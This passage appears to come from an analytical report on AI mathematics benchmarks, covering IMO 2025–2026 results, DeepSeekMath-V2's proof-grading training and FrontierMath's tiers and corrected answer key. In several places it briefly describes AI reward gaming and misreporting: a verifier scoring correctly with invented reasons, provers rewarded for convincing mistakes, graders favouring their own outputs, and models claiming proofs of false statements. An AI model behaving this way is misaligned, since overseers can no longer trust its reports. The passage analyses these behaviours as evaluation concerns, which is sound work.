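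There is more disagreement about what the IMO had asked for. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the AI companies, reported that companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. OpenAI was not one of those companies. Brown replied that the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier, but only about a version of the contest in Lean, which OpenAI declined because it was working on natural language. Before publishing, OpenAI spoke to one board member, who asked it to wait until after the ceremony, and it did. Google announced its result on 21 July, a week before the agreed date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the organisers had given permission. Harmonic, a smaller company, waited until 28 July.

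On this evidence, OpenAI broke no promise, though it could easily have learned of the others' agreement by asking. The volunteer's complaint is that OpenAI's actions led the press to write about machines in the week when it would have written about the students, and made rival companies hurry to get their own proofs marked.

### The same problems with public models

The MathArena researchers tested publicly available models on the same six problems. Each model made four attempts per problem. For each attempt, it wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and human graders scored only the winner. Epoch AI estimates that this generous procedure multiplies the computation by 10 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, or about 13 points, and the later GPT-5 scored 38.1%, or 16 points, both too low for a bronze medal.

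Within days of the contest, Huang and Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve Problems 1 to 5 with a better scaffold and no further training. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents. Their scaffold used only repeated calls to the same model, with web search and code switched off.

The first prompt tells the model to put rigour above finding an answer, and to present a partial result if it cannot find a full proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request, and it nearly always reached that limit before finishing an IMO problem. The program therefore asks it to review and improve its draft, which gives it another 32,768 tokens. The same model, under a different prompt, then grades the proof line by line and writes a report that separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification.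 The model revises its proof in response, and the cycle repeats. The program accepts a proof only after it passes the grader five times in a row, and rejects one that keeps failing. Huang and Yang rerun the whole procedure until they get a proof.

This reliance on self-grading looks odd beside the spring results, when models graded their own work very poorly. Huang and Yang did not measure their grader's accuracy, but after long use they judge that it seldom misses a critical error. Requiring five passes in a row also helps. If a grader wrongly accepts a bad proof 20% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept that proof five times in a row about once in 3,000 tries. A single model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so the real protection is probably weaker.

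The first version of the paper drew criticism for its prompts. For Problem 1, Huang and Yang had told the model to try induction, and for Problem 2 to use analytic geometry. Induction is the key to Problem 1, and a contestant who received that advice would have a large advantage. It is one of the kinds of help on Tao's list. Huang and Yang answered that the hints only shortened the search. They removed them, changed nothing else, and obtained proofs of both problems at a higher computational cost. Later they got all five problems without hints from two other models, Grok-4 and GPT-5. (They give the score as 85.7%, although five problems out of six are worth 83.3%.)

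That answers the objection about hints but not the one about search. The paper does not report how many runs each problem took, and a "higher computational cost" could mean twice as many or two hundred times as many. Huang and Yang compare their 85.7% with MathArena's 31.6% and conclude that the pipeline accounts for the difference, but the comparison does not equalise computation or count the pipeline's failed runs.

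Better evidence came from a contest held after they had published their code, so nobody could have fitted the prompts to its problems. MathArena ran the program with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. It scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

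The pipeline changes what the gold medals show about difficulty transfer. It updates no weights, so any ability it used was already in a model that Google had released before the contest, including the ability to solve Problem 1, which the same model had failed in MathArena's tests. OpenAI and Google may well have improved their models' proofs through new training, and a model that gets five proofs right in one submission each is much more useful than one that needs many rounds. But the older model could solve the same five problems with enough search, so it is hard to credit the new training with extending the range of problems the models can solve. The pipeline also failed on Problem 6 with all three models, so this much extra search did not make up for the missing idea.

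### The formal entries

Two other systems solved five problems with proofs in Lean. The organisers invited ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, to take part, and *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes its entry. Human experts translated the problems into formal statements during the contest. A separate geometry program solved Problem 2 instantly. Seed-Prover proved Problem 5 at its medium search setting and needed the heavy setting for Problems 1, 3 and 4.

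Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) also reached gold level, but it searches for proofs differently from Seed-Prover. Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and revises it using Lean's error messages until Lean accepts it. Aristotle builds the proof one step at a time in a tree search, as AlphaProof does, but a language model that reasons in ordinary prose guides the search. Aristotle also breaks a problem into lemmas and keeps those it has proved as context for later steps. Its developers note that the lead on theorem-proving tests has gone back and forth between the two designs.

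Lean checked these proofs, so nobody needed to argue about who had marked them, but the Lean statements of the problems were still open to dispute. As in 2024, most of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and a system has less to do if its Lean statement includes the answer. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, posted Lean versions on 16 July and warned that developers who reported formal results without agreeing on a common version would deserve criticism for evading comparison.

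To test Seed-Prover on more than the contest's six problems, ByteDance also ran it on 155 past IMO problems, and it proved 121 of them. The researchers take this as a sign that the 2025 result was not luck. But people have published solutions to all of these older problems in ordinary language, and a model that has read a solution may only need to translate it into Lean.

Epoch AI points out that the contest was especially unlucky for Harmonic. Its system, Aristotle, solved five problems, but Chen rated none of them as hard as the hardest one AlphaProof had solved the year before. The contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, a range that might have separated the 2025 systems. None of them solved Problem 6, and no AI system earned a perfect score until 2026.

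## Training on graded proofs, and perfect scores in 2026

In November 2025, four months after the gold-medal scores in Queensland, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that could match them and explained how it had trained the model to write proofs. OpenAI and Google had described their training only in general terms. By July 2026, several systems had perfect scores on a new Olympiad.

### Why a matching answer does not teach proof

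Problem 3 of the 2025 Olympiad has the answer 4. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model that tries a few small cases and guesses 4 gets the same reward as a model that proves it. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the guessing as much as the proving. Many Olympiad problems also ask for a proof of a stated fact, so they have no answer to match.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds that models trained on final answers don't learn to judge proofs either, and often accept proofs with obvious errors. This is a serious obstacle to training on proofs, because rewarding them requires a way to grade them. Lean can check proofs written in Lean, but DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs in ordinary prose.

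### How DeepSeek trained a grader and a prover

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, giving priority to olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that ask for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for them. Mathematicians then graded a random sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

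These marks were used to train the verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 gets a reward of 0.5.

A verifier can earn this reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 but inventing the reason. The mathematicians therefore also marked the verifier's reports, and the team used those marks to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is now multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of its reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The 0.96 is probably too high, because the verifier had been trained to get high marks from the meta-verifier.

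The prover, which comes last, writes a proof and then a report on it in the verifier's format. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward, and the self-report counts for 0.24. The self-report earns more credit the closer its score is to the verifier's, and that credit is multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark for its criticisms. When the verifier gives a proof 0, the prover earns nothing if it gave itself full marks and 0.24 if it correctly described the fatal error. A proof with a small gap earns 0.62 with an accurate report and at most 0.5 if the prover called it perfect.

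As a result, the prover can learn something even from problems that no attempt solves, the "cliffs" of ordinary reinforcement learning. Failed attempts can still earn different rewards, because some are nearly right and some describe their own faults better. On a hopeless problem, though, the prover mostly learns to recognise failure rather than to solve the problem.

As the prover improves, its errors get harder to spot and the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the marking. The verifier writes many independent reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier votes on every fault they list. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports giving the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to a person. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure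 replaced the human markers entirely.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's contest scores

On contest problems, the finished model starts by writing 64 proofs and 64 reports on each. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight reports, preferably ones that found faults, and writes a revised proof for each proof-report pair. The cycle repeats until a proof passes all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. This can produce more than 8,000 revised proofs for a single problem, and around half a million reports if each revision also gets 64.

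With this much search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO and failed on Problem 6, as did every other system. That score would have earned a gold medal. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad it solved four of six problems and got partial credit on a fifth, also enough for gold. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts marked the proofs for DeepSeek.

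DeepSeek released the model after all three contests had ended and their solutions were public, and the team's description of its data collection includes no filter to exclude them. Contamination is therefore harder to rule out than it was for the medals in Queensland. The training problems also included olympiads and selection tests, some of them about as hard as IMO problems. The scores are good evidence that a model can learn to write proofs from another model's grades, but weak evidence that it can solve problems harder than those it trained on.

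### When the reward comes from a learned grader

Checking a numerical answer against a reference is no harder when the problem is hard, and Lean's kernel checks long and short proofs by the same rules. A learned grader may be less reliable on harder problems, because it learns from expert-marked proofs that cover a limited range of difficulty. Beyond that range, the reward is only as good as the grader's ability to generalise, so both the prover's and the grader's abilities have to transfer. If the grader fails first, the prover is rewarded for convincing mistakes, and training makes them more common.

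Training on graded proofs doesn't need an answer key. A model could in principle practise on problems that nobody has solved, so the supply of solved problems would no longer limit how hard the training can be. Shao and colleagues say self-verification matters most for open problems.

They expect the grader to keep up because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and because more readings find more faults. If one reading catches an error 10% of the time, 64 independent readings will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the grader has never learned to detect that type of error, its chance of catching it is zero on every reading, so repetition doesn't help.

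Language models still had a lot of room to improve as graders a year later. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO, making 48 flawed solutions. Two experts marked these from 0 to 7. Their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and none of the 20 language models in the study agreed with the experts that closely. The experts gave identical marks only 58% of the time, though their marks were within a point of each other 85% of the time. So part of the disagreement comes with marking Olympiad proofs in general. Planted errors may also differ from the ones that models make on their own.

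In the same study, training models on flawed, program-generated proofs brought their marks closer to the experts'. But a contest score marked only by models depends on a grader that is less consistent than two mathematicians.

### The 2026 US Olympiad

The MathArena team tested models on the USAMO again in March 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 98%, or about 41 points out of 42. A year earlier, the best of the first six models tested by Petrov and colleagues averaged just under 5%.

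Human graders marked every solution for MathArena in 2025. In 2026, a jury of language models marked first, and the team then reviewed every solution by hand because model judges have known biases, including a preference for their own work. The problems also differed between the two years, but neither change could account for a rise from 5% to 98%. Because people reviewed every solution, the rise is one of the better-supported results of the year.

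Ranking models by such scores would be a mistake. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that proof contests are too small to compare models reliably and can only track the field's overall progress. Solutions to two of its other contests went to the official juries. The jury for the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition, a Hungarian contest for undergraduates, did not know that a language model had written the solutions. This blinding guards against prejudice for or against models better than anything the IMO has arranged.

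### Perfect scores in Shanghai

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai in July, with 666 contestants in 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). The gold threshold was 29 points, down from 35 in 2025. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reports that seven contestants, about one in 95, earned full marks. Five did so in 2025. The lower gold threshold suggests that the middle of the paper was harder for people than in 2025, but these numbers don't show that any problem was as hard as Problem 6 in 2025.

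Two Chinese companies got full marks on all six problems under the IMO's own judging. RedNote, which runs the social network Xiaohongshu, used its model dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes it as the lightest of three models in its family. Huawei's entry was named after its assistant, Celia. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, congratulating the company on "a perfect score of 42 points". Both companies have been credited with being first.

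*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* complains that no formal agreement or rules governed AI entries in 2025, so official marking was an improvement. GMA Network reports that the companies received the problems only after the contestants sat the exam. There is little reason to doubt that the twelve solutions are correct, but it is much less clear how the systems found them. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, explains that Huawei entered an agent built for contests, not a general model. It turns a problem into a formal representation, checks and backtracks through its intermediate results, and calls outside tools for algebra and drawing diagrams. The article does not give the running time, number of attempts or cost. Dolinar's congratulations were for the solutions, which are all that a marker can see. RedNote has said it will release dots-note-3.0 openly,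 which would let outsiders measure how often it succeeds on a single attempt.

AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, also solved all six problems, with proofs in Lean. The kernel's check makes a gap in the reasoning very unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the formal theorem matches the original problem. Human experts translated the 2024 and 2025 contest problems for AlphaProof and Seed-Prover. AxiomProver translates problems from ordinary language itself, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Because the system writes both the theorem and its proof, someone still has to compare the theorem with the original, which is manageable for six short contest problems. Speed was still a limit the previous December, when AxiomProver proved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition but finished only eight within the exam time, according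 to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026).

### Private tests of the same six problems

The most informative private test is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model released eight days after the second day of the exam. The model had no tools or scaffold, only an instruction to write a rigorous proof and a limit of 256,000 tokens. It wrote four independent solutions to each problem. Three language models, two of them Anthropic's, graded the solutions against a rubric, and all three accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one solution to each problem, which Anthropic had chosen in advance by its position in the packet, and gave each one 7 out of 7.

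Contamination is unlikely to explain the score, since the model's knowledge ends in May 2026 and it could not search the web. Repeated attempts don't explain it either. A model that solved each problem 90% of the time would get 24 out of 24 only about 8% of the time, so Opus 5's real success rate on these problems is probably above 90%. One attempt ran out of tokens, and Anthropic tried again with less thinking. The weak points are that Anthropic ran the test itself and that people marked only six of the 24 solutions.

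Other private results agree less well. An informal outside test gave full marks, 42 points, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The next model scored 28, one point short of gold. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a blog post from the coding-agent company Cline, also gives GPT-5.6 Sol 42 points but gives Fable 5 41 and Kimi K3 35. In Cline's test, two language models graded each proof with its source hidden, and another model settled their disagreements.

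Kimi K3's two scores differ by the value of one problem. A different prompt, an unlucky attempt or a stricter grader could have caused the difference, and six problems are too few to tell which. GPT-5.6 Sol's score seems reliable, since Cline cites other groups that reproduced it under different settings. For the other models, these tests support little more than a claim of "around gold or better".

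The scores are rough, but Cline puts the cost of a gold-medal score by a DeepSeek model at 12 cents, in a contest where the median contestant scored 16 points. Formal proof is still more expensive. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that recent agents that write Lean proofs can cost over $50 per problem.

### What a saturated contest can still measure

Once several systems score 42, the contest can't rank them or show how much harder a problem any of them could have solved, but it can still measure their reliability. In 2025 a public model needed an elaborate scaffold and an unknown number of runs to solve five problems. A year later Opus 5 solved all six in every set of attempts without a scaffold. This is a large gain in the success rate per attempt, which users of these models would notice.

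The Olympiad is a poor test of difficulty transfer because developers can train models on problems as hard as any likely to appear in it. The contest dates from 1959, so there are about 400 old IMO problems, and national olympiads, selection tests and shortlists add many thousands more. DeepSeek found over 17,000 suitable problems on one website. With a learned grader, developers can also train on problems that ask for proofs. A perfect score on a new IMO then shows that a model can solve unfamiliar problems of a familiar difficulty, which is generalisation, but a weaker form than solving problems harder than any in training.

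Epoch AI had made a similar point about the 2025 results. Models public in March 2025 already seemed to have much of what they needed to solve the USAMO problems they were failing, so Google's later success came mostly from an ability that was already there. The jump from 5% to 98% in a year may likewise owe a lot to models learning to write down and check arguments they could already partly find. No developer has published the controlled test that would settle this.

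One response is to choose test problems that models fail instead of problems that humans find hard. In August 2025 the MathArena researchers reviewed the year's major high-school contests and kept 12 problems that none of the leading models could solve. Such a set is a valid test only until someone trains a model on it.

Contest problems are also more convenient than real mathematics because the statement to be proved is always true, so a model never has to discover that it is false. *Beyond Benchmarks* tests this ability with false versions of recent research claims and finds that leading models still frequently claim to prove them.

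## FrontierMath: four tiers of difficulty and a corrected answer key

Developers can train a model on problems as hard as any that the next Olympiad is likely to contain. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the progress of AI, released FrontierMath, a test it designed to go well beyond that level. The problems are unpublished, a program checks the answers, and mathematicians have sorted the problems into tiers that run from undergraduate level to research. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. On the corrected version, the leading model did as well on the top tier as on the tiers below it, so rising scores on successive tiers may not show that models are solving harder and harder problems.

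### Answers that a program can check

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes how more than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems. Each problem had to be new, so that no model could have read its solution. Its answer had to be something a program can compare with the key, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. Someone who skipped the mathematics had to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer, so many of the answers are very large numbers. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for errors, ambiguity and ease of guessing, and assessed its difficulty.

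In one of the public samples, the solver has to find a polynomial p(x) of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y) breaks into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines, when x and y may be complex numbers. The curve always contains the line x = y, and for most polynomials the rest of it is a single piece. To leave only one possible answer, p must also have real coefficients, contain only odd powers of x, begin with x^19 and end with −19x. The solver submits the value of p(19).

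The simplest candidate, x^19, fails because its curve consists only of lines. The polynomial that works is a version of a Chebyshev polynomial, which turns the cosine of an angle into the cosine of a multiple of that angle. It satisfies p(2 cos θ) = 2 cos 19θ. Adding a nineteenth of a full turn to θ does not change cos 19θ, so p takes the same value at many pairs of points, and these pairs trace out nine ellipses besides the line x = y. The value of p(19) comes from a sequence that begins with 2 and 19, where each new number is 19 times the last one minus the one before it. The next numbers are 359 and 6,802, and the 18th new number is p(19) = 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

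The 25-digit answer is too long to guess, but a solver who remembers this property of Chebyshev polynomials can reach it in a few lines without knowing why no other polynomial qualifies. Proving that no other polynomial does takes results from group theory, but the checking program is not given a proof.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each, but it has to answer after 660,000 tokens. It submits a short program that returns its answer and gets either one point or none.

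### How Epoch AI defined the tiers

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, has a finer breakdown:

- **Tier 1** is close to hard undergraduate or Olympiad problems, except that solvers may use more advanced tools.
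- **Tier 2** is at the level of late graduate courses.
- **Tier 3** resembles the exploratory questions that students meet early in a doctorate.
- **Tier 4** comes mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a small project in their own field and then compressed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

The tiers reflect experts' judgments of how much training a person needs to solve a problem and how long the work takes. Epoch AI estimates that a researcher in the right field needs several hours for a typical problem and days for the hardest, or weeks for some Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Timothy Gowers, who had marked AlphaProof's solutions a few months earlier, looked at some of the research-level problems in 2024 and found them "at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems".

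For Tier 4, Epoch AI paid mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025 to finish the set. The number theorist Ken Ono posed what he considered a good PhD-level open question, and o4-mini solved it in about ten minutes after working through a simplified version. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten questions the model could not solve.

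This filter can let through problems that o4-mini sometimes solves. If o4-mini would solve a problem on 30% of its attempts and the author tries it once, the problem passes the filter 70% of the time. Some Tier 4 problems may therefore have been within a 2025 model's reach from the start. Problems that one model cannot solve also need not be hard for a later model with different strengths.

### OpenAI's stake in the problems

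The six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested in 2024 all scored under 2%. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that Epoch AI had not told the public until the day of the o3 announcement. One of Epoch AI's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

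Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the contract. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose who had paid. It asked for permission before the November launch and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them never heard this. Besiroglu, then the institute's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch AI should have pushed harder for the right to be open.

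OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. A reply in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* proposed asking for the promise in writing, since breaking a signed agreement would carry a greater legal risk. The promise also didn't cover using the problems to decide which training methods work best. Doing so, like training on the problems, makes the score a poor guide to performance on new ones. OpenAI staff denied using the problems this way for o1 or o3, but outsiders couldn't check.

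Epoch AI's remedy was a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, but the set did not yet exist in January 2025. Elliot Glazer, who led the project, believed OpenAI's figure but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on held-out problems.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test and measured a score of about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more test-time compute, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another benchmark, also found that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested before the release. These reasons are all plausible, and none involves cheating. But OpenAI ran the December test alone, so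 outsiders can't tell how much of the 25% score came from the model's ability and how much from the computation used on each problem.

### Scores on held-out problems

OpenAI eventually had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Three of Epoch AI's posts compare how OpenAI's models did on the problems OpenAI had and on those it did not. For GPT-5 Pro, the table counts problems solved in either of two runs.

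| Model | Tier | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

A model that had memorised solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had (third column) than on the rest (fourth column). On Tier 4 the opposite happened, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. On Tiers 1–3 GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither of that model's differences between the two columns is statistically significant.

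This comparison works only if the two groups of problems are equally hard. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher on the held-out problems, and a gap that wide would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred if the groups were equally hard. The held-out problems in that tier are therefore probably easier for models, which could hide a modest benefit from access to the other problems. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI also had the statements of the held-out problems and could have worked out the solutions itself.

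Better evidence came in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had the highest scores on the corrected benchmark. OpenAI had exclusive access to the answers, so that access was evidently not necessary for a very high score.

### Scores on the original problems

These are the best or most informative results on the original version. Epoch AI produced all of them in single runs, but its November 2024 tests used a different set-up from the later ones.

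| When | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | best of six models | under 2% | |
| April 2025 | o3 | about 10% | |
| July 2025 | best model when Tier 4 opened | | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (Tiers 1–3), GPT-5 Pro (Tier 4) | 29% | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |

Some of this rise came from larger compute budgets. In November 2025 Epoch AI allowed models ten times as many tokens because they kept running out. GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit and 29% under the new one, though two runs can differ that much by chance. GPT-5.4 Pro's Tier 4 result may also reflect a larger budget. It solved 38% of the problems in one run, the same share that ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 solved together.

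*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. One run solved 29% of them, and all 32 together solved 46%. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no run had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

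Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems were solved at least once across all runs of all models. Most of these were solved by several models, but ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other model did, probably because only it could search the web. Epoch AI guessed that more runs of the same models would never raise the combined share above 70%. It also proposed a useful way to interpret a new model's score, in which gains on problems that older models had solved at least once show greater reliability, and gains on problems that none had solved show new abilities.

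By this standard, the Tier 4 results contained some real advances. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, and four of the 15 problems it solved had not been solved by any model before. Joel Hass, who studies low-dimensional topology, contributed one of the four and then offered a harder version, which the model also solved. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem that no model had solved before, but it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI allows literature searches in some of its tests, and finding an obscure paper is a useful skill, but it is not the skill the author meant to test.

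### The correction of June 2026

At launch, a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 5% of problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% in its estimates. OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, 量子位 reports, and Epoch AI began an audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspect problems, and mathematicians reviewed each case. By May 2026, the audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

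On 12 June Epoch AI released a second version, which corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The new version has 338 problems, of which 43 are in Tier 4 and 12 are public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical.

An earlier fix concerned a public problem with a mistake in its statement. Several models kept answering 281,718,171,540, and Epoch AI marked them wrong until it found in January 2026 that this was the right answer to the problem as printed. That month it also found that a faulty grader had denied five models credit for a Tier 4 problem they had solved.

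On the original Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. If each of those errors caused the checker to reject a right answer, a perfect solver would have scored only 62%. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4, which it could not have done on the original if the ceiling was 62%. Epoch AI reports that scores rose for all models and that their ranking stayed much the same.

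The correction also means that the plateau in the experiment with 32 runs came partly from errors in the test. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of 300 problems had errors. The other 57% is the same share that models had solved at least once by October 2025. The two sets of problems can't be identical, since models would then have solved every sound problem and no faulty one. But many of the problems that seemed out of reach must have had a wrong answer in the key, and more attempts by GPT-5 would not have helped on those.

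Peer review missed these errors because few people saw the problems, which were kept secret so that the solutions would stay out of training data. Each problem was checked only by its author and a few reviewers, who may not have wanted to repeat several days of calculation, whereas a published problem would also have been corrected by readers. The best models were useful for checking the problems because they worked them out.

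The models used to find the errors are most likely to flag a problem when their own answer differs from the key. If a model makes the same mistake as a problem's author, the error goes unnoticed and the model keeps the point. The audit may therefore have removed more errors that lowered the models' scores than errors that raised them. The mathematicians' reviews guard against wrong corrections but not against errors that nobody flagged.

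### The hardest tier for people and for models

In 2025 the tiers worked as intended, and models solved a larger share of the problems on lower tiers. GPT-5.4 Pro still scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. The difference disappeared on the corrected version, where Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June. In September, 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. OpenAI put the model's own score on the tier at 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

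Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so a score near 88% can easily move five points either way by chance from one run to the next. Fable 5's scores therefore do not prove that the tiers are equally hard for it. But they make it unlikely that Tier 4 is much harder for it, contrary to what the human ratings predict.

The correction may have helped close the gap. Epoch AI removed 14% of Tier 4 but less than 2% of Tiers 1–3, and if the removed problems were among the most intricate, Tier 4 became easier. Some of Fable 5's failures in Tiers 1–3 may also come from errors that remain in the answer key. But the difficulty ratings were unlikely to suit models well anyway, because much of what makes a Tier 4 problem hard for a person is the specialist background, which takes years to acquire, and a model has been trained on a large part of the literature in every field. Weeks of careful calculation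 are also less of an obstacle for a system that can write and run a program in seconds.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, reported that models with impressive FrontierMath scores went in circles on competition problems for ninth-graders. OpenAI had by then reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath and nearly the same on Tier 3 alone, while Epoch AI found that the model did better on Tier 1. The model's results across the tiers thus differed depending on who ran the test and with what scaffold.

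This is a serious problem for the evidence on difficulty transfer. If a developer trained a model only on problems like those in Tiers 1–3 and it then did well on Tier 4, the result would show success on harder problems only if Tier 4 were harder for that model. Otherwise, it would show only that the model can handle a different kind of problem. An experimenter would first have to measure how hard the problems are for the model before that training, with many attempts per problem and a reliable answer key, which FrontierMath lacked until June 2026.

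Still, the rise from under 2% to 87% is far too large for the errors to explain. Even if 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been unanswerable in 2024, a score of 2% on the whole set would be less than 4% on the valid problems. Newer models solved problems that earlier models could not, on a test whose solutions were not public. As with the Olympiad models, though, outsiders don't know how hard the training problems were.

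### What a correct answer leaves untested

FrontierMath checks answers the same way as the reinforcement learning used to train many reasoning models. If that training teaches a model to reach right answers through incomplete reasoning, the benchmark will also reward it for doing so. 量子位 reports that models had solved only three Tier 4 problems when the tier opened, and that these solutions relied on correct assumptions the models had not justified.

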